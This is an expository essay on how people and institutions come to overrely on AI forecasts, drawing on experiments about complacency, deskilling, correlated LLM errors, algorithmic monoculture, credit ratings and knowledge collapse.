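Some of this behavior looks like the sensible saving of effort described above, since people checked more when they had more to gain from being right. In another experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Time pressure had the opposite effect. Among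 people who used the chatbot at least twice, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced the share of puzzles they solved when the chatbot was wrong from 20% to 12%.

But saving effort can't explain why people became so confident, because people who skip checking an answer to save time should be less sure of it. In the first experiment, average confidence rose from 65% to 77% with access to the chatbot, while average accuracy rose by only about 5 percentage points because the chatbot's wrong answers canceled out most of the benefit of its right ones.

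Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a more extreme version of this. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the AI model was almost always wrong.

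In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Access to the AI therefore led people to give up answers that they would have gotten right.

Only one of the five experiments measured confidence. Without AI or payment, participants were 30% confident on average and got 28% right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, they were 76% confident and got 10% right.

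Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. In one version, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and a message reminded them of this before every question. Those with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 1% when no money was at stake and the AI's answer appeared automatically. They got 16% right, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by typing "I don't know" for every question.

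Both studies show that many people barely check AI answers to begin with. Neither shows complacency developing, because nobody used the AI long enough to learn how reliable it was. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much. If it did, the change would often be harmless, since people would have a good answer to give.

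### What may be different for forecasts

Both studies used questions with known answers. A person can work through a puzzle and see that the chatbot's answer is wrong, but can't do this with a forecast about 2040. Forecast users also rarely get the immediate feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants. For both reasons, they may check even less than people did in the experiments.

But following an accurate forecaster is usually a good idea. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time, and the film AI nearly always did, while the best AI forecasters roughly match superforecasters. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically better system can be optimal in "probabilistic settings". Most people who accepted 80% of such a system's forecasts without much thought would probably do better than if they had relied on their own guesses.

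Forecasts also come with their own statement of uncertainty, so a person who repeats a forecast of 7% is already admitting that they don't know whether colds will halve. But they may treat the 7% itself as well established, when it may be a rough guess on a question that nobody can forecast well. People seem to be bad at noticing this mistake. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the participants who worked with an overconfident AI realized that it was overconfident. Working with it improved their accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for people whose AI stated its confidence accurately. Li and Steyvers' participants did learn to correct for the AI's overconfidence, but they had feedback after every judgment.

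### Making your own forecast first

One popular remedy is to write down your own forecast before you look at the AI's. This stops the AI's number from influencing yours, and you can use large gaps between the two to decide which rationales to read closely. If your forecast is 40% and the AI's is 7%, one of them may be based on a misunderstanding of the question.

People who already have an opinion tend to stick to it even when the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. When correct AI advice conflicted with people's own judgment, they adopted it only 34% of the time. They rejected conflicting advice that was wrong 80% of the time. The AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and it was right in about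 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up with the right answer in about 18 of the 34 cases, while copying the AI would have given them 21.

Stubbornness protects people against AI errors, but it does more harm than good if the AI is usually right. Committing to a forecast in writing takes time and might make people even more stubborn. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. If your forecasts are so much worse than the AI's that they deserve no weight, an hour spent on one gains you little except practice at a skill that might otherwise fade.

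### Prompts that force people to think

Another remedy is an interface that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos called such features "cognitive forcing functions" and reported in 2021 that they can reduce overreliance. A forecasting website could ask users to name one reason the forecast might be wrong before it lets them copy the number into a report.

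The people who most need these prompts may be the least willing to use them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same 2021 paper as finding that people who enjoy thinking less than others do are more likely to overrely on AI. Withholding the AI's answers, as one unpopular version of Ming's experiment did, also deprives people of good forecasts they would have copied. A prompt that leaves the forecast visible avoids that loss, but users can fill in the box without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs.

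Prompts also take time on every forecast, including the good ones. Two extra minutes on each of 1,000 forecasts add up to about 33 hours. It makes more sense to show the prompt only when the stakes are high or the question is unlike those in the system's record. People are then also less likely to learn to click through it without reading.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

The third remedy takes away the person's chance to copy the AI. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI system answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

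hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. In the third term, the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI. The table shows the results when people are right 70% of the time. For comparison, a majority vote among three such people is right 78% of the time and needs 2.42 people on average, because the third person votes only if the first two disagree.

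| AI alone | Tree | People needed per question |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 83% | 1.38 |
| 90% | 87% | 1.34 |
| 99% | 91% | 1.30 |

The tree is an impressive way to use an AI that is about as good as the people. When the AI is much better than they are, the tree makes the AI's answers worse, because two people who make the same mistake can overrule it. People tend to stop checking an AI that is right 99% of the time, and with such an AI the tree would produce about nine times as many errors as the AI alone.

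Berger and colleagues tested the tree on two sets of geopolitical forecasts, after converting the probabilities to "yes" or "no". They used a cutoff of 50% for people and chose the best cutoff for the AI. The first set had 52 questions from a competition between people and statistical models. The second had 422 questions from ForecastBench, with forecasts from 500 members of the public and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The tree was more accurate than a three-person vote by 10.4 percentage points on the first set and 4.5 on the second. It also needed 28% fewer people on the first set.

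But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on both sets, and on all four other datasets tested. One reason is that, on both sets, people agreed with each other more than with the AI, so the second person often repeated the first one's mistake. Today's AI forecasters are much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a tree using ordinary members of the public would probably fall further behind them, though one using two superforecasters might do better.

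*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. Across ten datasets, none of which included geopolitical forecasts, the tree was more accurate by about 4.5 points on average because it made better use of correct AI answers. When the AI was wrong, however, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than a person with AI advice, since the second person sided with the AI's wrong answer about half the time. This is a serious weakness in a remedy for complacency, which is supposed to catch the errors that a good system still makes.

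Converting forecasts to "yes" or "no" for the tree also hides large disagreements. If a person forecasts 45% and an AI forecasts 3%, a 50% cutoff would turn both into "no", so they would count as agreeing and the second person would not be consulted. One could call in the second person whenever the two forecasts differ by more than, say, 15 percentage points, but Berger and colleagues tested only yes-or-no answers.

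The tree does guarantee that a person has approved every decision, which may matter to a court or a regulator even if it lowers accuracy. But it takes a lot of human work. The first person has to answer every question without help, and the second had to step in for 22 to 49% of the cases in the ten datasets. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, 1,000 questions would take about 1,300 human judgments. Reviewing one forecast in five at random would take 200, and would not change the accuracy of the AI's other 800 answers.

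## What happens to human forecasting skill

Spot checks only work if somebody can still tell a good forecast from a bad one. People who get their forecasts from AI will have less practice at this, and they may also miss what they would have learned by making forecasts themselves. Most people who ask an AI system about the common cold have never tried to make such estimates, so they have little skill to lose. The risk is greater for analysts and economists who forecast regularly, and for beginners who would otherwise have learned to forecast and eventually replaced them.

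There don't seem to be any experiments yet on whether people forecast worse after months of using AI forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from medicine and programming.

### What people gain from making a forecast

Harford argues that the process of forecasting is often valuable in itself. He compares using an AI forecaster to having an LLM write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who typed the prompt has missed the thinking that drafting and redrafting involve. A good scenario-planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think about possible futures in a structured way. A ministry that buys an AI prediction of an oil shortage may get a better forecast than its staff would have produced, but the staff won't have argued about what to do if the shortage comes.

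The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments moderates people's political attitudes. Harford thinks this is because good forecasts require an open mind. To estimate the chance that a president you dislike will be re-elected, you have to look for reasons people might vote for that president. You could find the same reasons in an AI forecaster's rationale, but reading them may not change your attitudes as much as looking for them yourself.

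Very few people have ever entered a forecasting tournament, so very few can lose this benefit by relying on AI. The loss is probably larger for organizations whose members used to forecast together and now buy AI forecasts instead. They could still meet to make their own forecast before looking at the AI's.

### Do experts get worse?

The best-known evidence that AI can erode experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, a very different task from forecasting. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on their screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on only some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies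 without it.

In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less focused and motivated without it.

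But the patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She adds that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent on each examination, which could strongly affect how much they found.

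The results with AI are a further reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. This difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become worse at finding them, even with AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the table's percentages are not directly comparable between countries.

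| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was gone, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A moderate decline is therefore possible, but the Polish study's estimate of a 31% fall in the odds is outside this range. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

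Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the evidence that AI makes experts worse is weak. But a forecaster who uses AI on most days is in a similar position to the Polish doctors, which makes the Norwegian result only partly reassuring.

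### Do beginners still learn?

Beginners may never acquire a skill if AI does the work for them. The evidence for this is somewhat stronger, though it isn't about forecasting either. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

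The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they supervise an AI. This may be because the group without AI got more practice. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

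The way people used the assistant may have mattered a lot. The seven programmers who asked it only conceptual questions scored 65% on average, while the four who had it write all their code scored 39%. But the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin also caution that the experiment lasted about an hour, while people normally build skills over months or years.

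Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning on average. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised 211 participants' scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose how to use the AI in these experiments too, but it seems plausible that explanations, unlike ready-made answers, help people learn.

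AI forecasters supply both an answer and the reasoning behind it, but a busy user will probably read only the answer and may have trouble defending it later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 people wrote programs with or without AI. Two days later, 41% of those who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of the code they submitted, compared with 4% of the others.

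### Can an AI teach people to be less overconfident?

People might also learn from an AI's probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment on medical images, again not on forecasting. The researchers asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, and finally 180 with no AI and no feedback.

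The AI was right about 94% of the time, but its probabilities were too cautious for that level of accuracy because it was trained on human probability judgments. One group saw these probabilities. A second saw them after a correction that made them well calibrated and moved over 80% of them to 10% or below or to 90% or above. A third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". The table shows the calibration error in their Brier scores, where lower is better.

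| What people saw | AI's error | People's error before seeing the AI | People's error after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | No clear change |
| Only "blast" or "non-blast" | | 0.067 | No clear change |

Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. This makes sense because the novices were right only about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure has an expected Brier score of 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Claiming 70% would improve it to 0.21. The AI was right 94% of the time, so it should give much more confident probabilities. Giving 70% every time would worsen its expected score from 0.06 to 0.11. The well-calibrated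 AI's level of confidence was therefore appropriate only for someone as accurate as the AI.

People became less extreme in general but didn't learn which cells were hard to judge, and their ability to tell the two kinds apart improved no more than in the other groups. This change is probably the same drift toward an AI's confidence that Li, Yang and colleagues found when people predicted incomes. Such drift helps when the AI's typical confidence happens to suit the person's ability.

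The experiment tested people only within a single session, so the improvement may not last. If it carries over to forecasting, moving LLM forecasts further from 50% to correct them could make them more accurate but less useful for teaching overconfident beginners. This conflict between accuracy and teaching may be milder than with blood cells, since even the best forecasters often can't justify going above 90% or below 10% on hard political questions. The researchers suggest keeping an AI's accurate probabilities available and clearly labeling any version meant for teaching, rather than secretly distorting the probabilities.

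### The dispute over Furman's economists

These concerns came up in October 2026 in an argument about the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Jason Furman chaired under President Obama. In *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026), Furman said that if he ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff members and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. He said the council would still need people to attend meetings and talk to Congress and the press.

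Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who also worked at the council, objected that junior staff become senior experts. In Irwin's *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (2026), she points out that Furman's own staff later ran economic policy at the Treasury and founded a budget research center at Yale. In a Bloomberg column, which 凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家* (2026) summarizes in Chinese, she says her years at the council and the Fed led to her best-known work, the Sahm rule, which uses rising unemployment to detect the start of a recession. She also thinks people are more likely than AI to tell a president that an idea is bad, especially economists on loan from universities, who have less to lose.

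Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, doubts that AI will reduce the need for economists. He built AI tools at two federal offices and says both ended up needing more economists, because demand for research grew as it got better and faster. This can happen, but if AI lets each economist do three times as much, an office needs more of them only if demand for its work more than triples. Even then, the new economists might spend their time directing AI and never learn to make a forecast without it.

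Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, replied that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 people did. In the 1990s he held a junior job there that included work on the administration's economic forecast, and he estimates that AI could do 95% of that job. The other 5% was tasks such as fetching a new tie for his boss, Joseph Stiglitz. But he thinks AI couldn't replace him as chair, because that job is mostly meetings, briefings and testimony.

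This reply partly supports Sahm. If the country will still need human chairs, they have to learn economics somewhere, and Furman writes that he wouldn't be the person he is today without his junior job. The council has a weak incentive to train people, because most of its staff soon leave and other employers get the benefit. A chair could reasonably decide that AI is better value for the council, even if the country would be better off with the junior economists. That is an argument for paying for training deliberately, perhaps in jobs where juniors make their own forecasts and then compare them with the AI's, rather than for having people do routine work that AI does better.

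### When losing the skill matters

Losing some forecasting skills would matter no more than losing mental arithmetic to calculators. If you can no longer tell whether the evidence supports a probability of 7% or 9%, you can ask a second AI system, and the difference will rarely change a decision.

Working out what to ask is a more important skill. An AI can point out that halving recorded colds isn't the same as halving actual colds, but someone has to tell it which one a philanthropist cares about. A person who can't judge evidence may also not notice that a forecast leaves out something they know about their own company. If people lost these skills, AI forecasts would be less useful to them even if the forecasts kept improving.

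Most people can do without forecasting skill, as long as some experts can still investigate when an AI forecaster starts to fail or is asked a new kind of question. Scoring forecasts against outcomes takes no forecasting skill, but for questions about 2040 the outcomes will come too late to help. If the remaining experts all learned to forecast by reading AI rationales, they may overlook the same things the AI does.

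Professionals who want to keep the skill can practice on questions that resolve within weeks, and look at the AI forecast only after writing down their own. Five forecasts a month at half an hour each would take 30 hours a year. Scoring those 60 forecasts would also help them decide how much weight to give their own opinion.

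## What happens when a whole society relies on the same forecasts

Suppose 100 people each estimate next year's harvest with a typical error of 10%, and an AI forecaster's typical error is 6%. Each person's estimate would usually be more accurate if they copied the AI. But if they don't copy it, a market or committee that averages their 100 estimates may get a result much more accurate than any one of them, and more accurate than the AI's. If everyone copies the AI, the average is just the AI's estimate, with the same 6% typical error.

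### How many opinions are a hundred forecasts worth?

Averaging helps less when people tend to miss in the same direction. If N equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the group is equivalent to about two independent forecasters (100 / 50.5). Recruiting more people barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 / r, where r is the correlation.

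| Correlation of errors | Independent opinions that 100 are worth | Error of the average, if each person's error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.5 |

If the errors in the harvest estimates have a correlation of 0.1, the average of the estimates is off by about 3.3%. When everyone switches to the AI forecast, each person's error falls from 10% to 6%, but the error of the average rises from about 3.3% to 6%.

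Giving your own estimate some weight doesn't fully solve this. If the AI's errors are unrelated to people's, each person does best by giving their own estimate 26% of the weight and the AI's 74%. If all 100 people do this, their average is off by 4.5%. If they instead average their own estimates first and then give the AI forecast 23% of the weight, the error falls to 2.9%. The best weight on the AI is therefore about three times as high for an individual as for the group.

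This harm occurs only if the crowd would forecast better than the AI without its help. On ForecastBench, the best AI systems roughly match the median of a group of superforecasters, so on many questions society may lose little by relying on them. Crowds will probably keep an advantage longest where their members know different things, as when farmers can each look at their own fields.

Sharing a forecast can also do damage when nobody averages anything, because people then make mistakes at the same time. Imagine 100 grain importers who each have a 10% chance per year of misjudging the harvest and running short. If their mistakes are independent, about ten run short in a typical year, and more than 20 do so less than once in a thousand years. If they all switch to one AI forecast that is wrong only 5% of the time, the average number running short falls from ten to five a year, but all 100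 run short together about once every twenty years. The country may therefore face a greater risk of hunger even though each importer is less likely to run short.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

People could avoid some of this by using different AI systems, if those systems made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 LLMs. For multiple-choice questions, it measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

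| Test | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, users who choose the two best systems may get two that fail on the same questions.

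These percentages aren't the r in the formula, but a third test gives a closer figure. In it, 20 LLMs rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their errors were measured against the researchers' own ratings. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, 100 models are worth about one and a half independent ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper about panels of LLMs that grade other models' work, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the same formula, nine judges worth two independent votes would have a correlation of about 0.44.

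Some of the shared errors may not be errors. Whether a résumé suits a job is partly a matter of opinion, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a reasonable view that the researchers didn't share. The answer key of a multiple-choice test can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, though there were nine wrong answers to choose from. Either a popular misconception or a mistake in the key could explain this.

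None of this research is about forecasting. r is harder to measure there because when an unlikely event happens, every sound forecast of it looks wrong at once. The correlation that matters is between avoidable errors. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of it for AI forecasters, but it probably isn't low, since one false report from a major news agency could mislead all of them at the same time.

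### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a problem that arises even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

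Suppose only one of three applicants is good. A human evaluator ranks the good one first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

| What the firms use | Firm A gets the good applicant | Firm B gets the good applicant | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.2% |
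| A uses the algorithm, B its own evaluator | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but when both use it, both do slightly worse than if neither had. An applicant whom the first firm wrongly passes over gets a fresh assessment from the second if each firm has its own human evaluator, but if they share an algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

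They prove that under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and has this effect, but not that every such algorithm does. In the example, the loss disappears once the algorithm ranks the good applicant first at least 62.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

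The result also applies to forecasts when people compete for the same things, or when it would be useful for them to try different things. Two foundations that each fund one of three projects against the common cold are in much the same position as the two firms. The result doesn't apply to two people deciding whether to take an umbrella, since neither loses anything if the other reads the same forecast.

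Even if the total loss is small, it may fall heavily on a few people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But someone whom the models misjudge has few other employers to turn to, and a borrower would have few other lenders if every bank used similar AI forecasts of who will repay.

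### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks and investors relied too heavily on a shared set of forecasts, credit ratings. A credit rating from an agency such as Moody's is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators had written these grades into their rules. A bond's rating helped determine how much capital a bank had to hold against it, and many funds could buy only bonds above a certain grade. A bank that did its own research and disagreed with a rating still had to use the rating for these purposes, which made the research less valuable.

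The agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from American mortgages. Such a security might lose money only if more than 20 of 100 mortgages default, when each has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is below 0.1%, as with the grain importers. But a nationwide fall in house prices can push many borrowers into default together, and the agencies badly underestimated this risk. Investors everywhere used the same few agencies, so they all made the same mistake.

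In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, responded with *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (CRA stands for credit rating agency). It called on regulators to remove ratings from laws and rules, and on banks and investors to assess credit risks themselves. The FSB (2010) said that using ratings in regulation had implied an official "seal of approval" and had helped to reduce firms' own capacity to assess risk. It also warned of "cliff effects", in which a small downgrade can force many funds to sell a bond at once because they may hold only bonds above a certain grade.

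AI forecasts could produce the same effect if officials wrote them into rules. If insurers had to stop covering any area with a forecast flood risk above 10%, an area would lose coverage when its forecast rose from 9.9% to 10.1%, even though two runs of the same system on the same day can differ by more than that.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Bond issuers usually paid for their own ratings, and the FSB's *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings* says flawed incentives at the agencies made the overreliance worse. People who buy AI forecasts mostly want accurate ones, although a bond issuer could still ask five systems for a forecast and publish the most flattering. AI forecasts are also easier to score, because they are probabilities and can cover thousands of questions that resolve within months. But scores from calm years wouldn't have exposed the agencies' mistake about house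 prices, and they might not expose a similar mistake by an AI forecaster.

The most important difference is that regulations don't yet seem to rely on AI forecasts in a comparable way. It would be wise to keep it that way, because ratings proved hard to remove. G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's principles in November 2010, but the FSB said in a later review that authorities needed to speed up the work, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper. Finding alternatives to the ratings had proved difficult.

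### What the Bank of England said in 2026

In its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England warned that common weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, which is close to what happened with the ratings.

In 2026 the Bank thought this danger was growing but not yet serious. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in April that financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks could increase rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In a June speech, she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). But if AI agents respond in the same way to the same triggers, they could make markets more volatile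 in a crisis. One possible safeguard is a market-wide switch that limits or stops trading.

In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that AI was connecting financial firms more closely because they shared technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw a risk of faster withdrawals of deposits and investments even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. In an October survey of financial firms, 80% used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

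Buying from different suppliers may not prevent failures from happening together. Experts noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that related failures can occur within and between firms even when the underlying models differ.

Human traders, though, are hardly independent of each other. In the simulated markets of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLMs used less varied strategies than people did, but kept prices near the asset's real value and showed only a weak tendency to create bubbles. Similar behavior is less dangerous when the shared strategy is a good one. The experiments can't show what happens when all the LLMs misjudge the asset's value, which is the case that worries the Bank. Better evidence may come from *Project Logos* (2026), in which the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and other central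 banks are studying LLMs as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

### Who will pay to find things out?

Forecasters need facts that others gather, such as news reports, survey results and prices. If good forecasts are nearly free, fewer people may pay for that work.

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a version of this problem in financial markets. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do it, and prices would have nothing to reflect. Suppose satellite pictures of oil tanks cost $50,000 and let a trader earn $200,000 before others learn what they show. If AI forecasters can work that out from the trades, and everyone else reacts within minutes, the trader may earn only $30,000. The trader stops buying the pictures, and the AI forecasts get worse because nobody is looking at the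 tanks.

This problem partly corrects itself. As forecasts get worse, knowing what is in the tanks becomes more profitable, and eventually somebody buys the pictures again. Prices therefore have to stay slightly wrong, by just enough that trading on the research covers its cost.

The correction is weaker for people who can't trade on what they discover. A local newspaper that reveals a factory is about to close earns money only if people read the story, and a forecast with 212 sources may not send paying readers to any of them. If the newspaper shuts down, forecasts about the town get worse, but starting a new paper doesn't become any more profitable.

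Even people who have their own evidence may stop sharing it. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of information cascades. Suppose people decide one after another whether a new product will succeed. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people decided but not their clues. If the first two say yes, a third person whose clue points to no should still say yes, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position.

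If people follow their own clue whenever the evidence is tied, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many people join. If 100 people pooled their clues instead, the majority would almost never be wrong. Each person in a cascade behaves sensibly, but the others never learn what evidence the third and later people had.

Probabilities can prevent this because they reveal more than a yes or no. After two people have said yes, a third with a contrary clue should give a probability of 70%, while one whose clue agrees should give 93%, so later people can tell which clue the third person had. This no longer works if everyone repeats the AI's number unchanged, which may be the best policy for each of them. Analysts might then publish an AI forecast as their own view, and the AI might find their articles and treat them as further support. Society as a whole would be counting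 the same evidence twice, and this would be hard to detect because each article would have a different author.

### The knowledge collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which this kind of problem can get much worse over time. Good decisions in the model require both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how soon one will need the money. People who study their own situation also produce a little general knowledge that others can use, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution online. But they have no private incentive to produce that general knowledge, because each person's contribution is tiny.

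AI gives people advice about their own situation, so they study less. Their decisions improve at first, but they also contribute less general knowledge, and the existing stock gradually goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge, L is what people's learning adds in each period and D is how much the world changes, then

1 / next period's X = 1 / (X + L) + D

For example, if X is 4, L is 1 and D is 0.05, learning exactly makes up for the changes and X stays at 4. If AI leads people to learn half as much, and learning stays at that level, X gradually falls to about 2.9. But as X falls, people would learn even less, because studying your own situation is less useful when you have less general knowledge to apply to it, so X would fall further.

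In the worst case, general knowledge can disappear altogether if AI is accurate enough and people learn much less when it does some of the learning for them. More accurate AI can therefore make people worse off in the long run, even though each person is right to use it.

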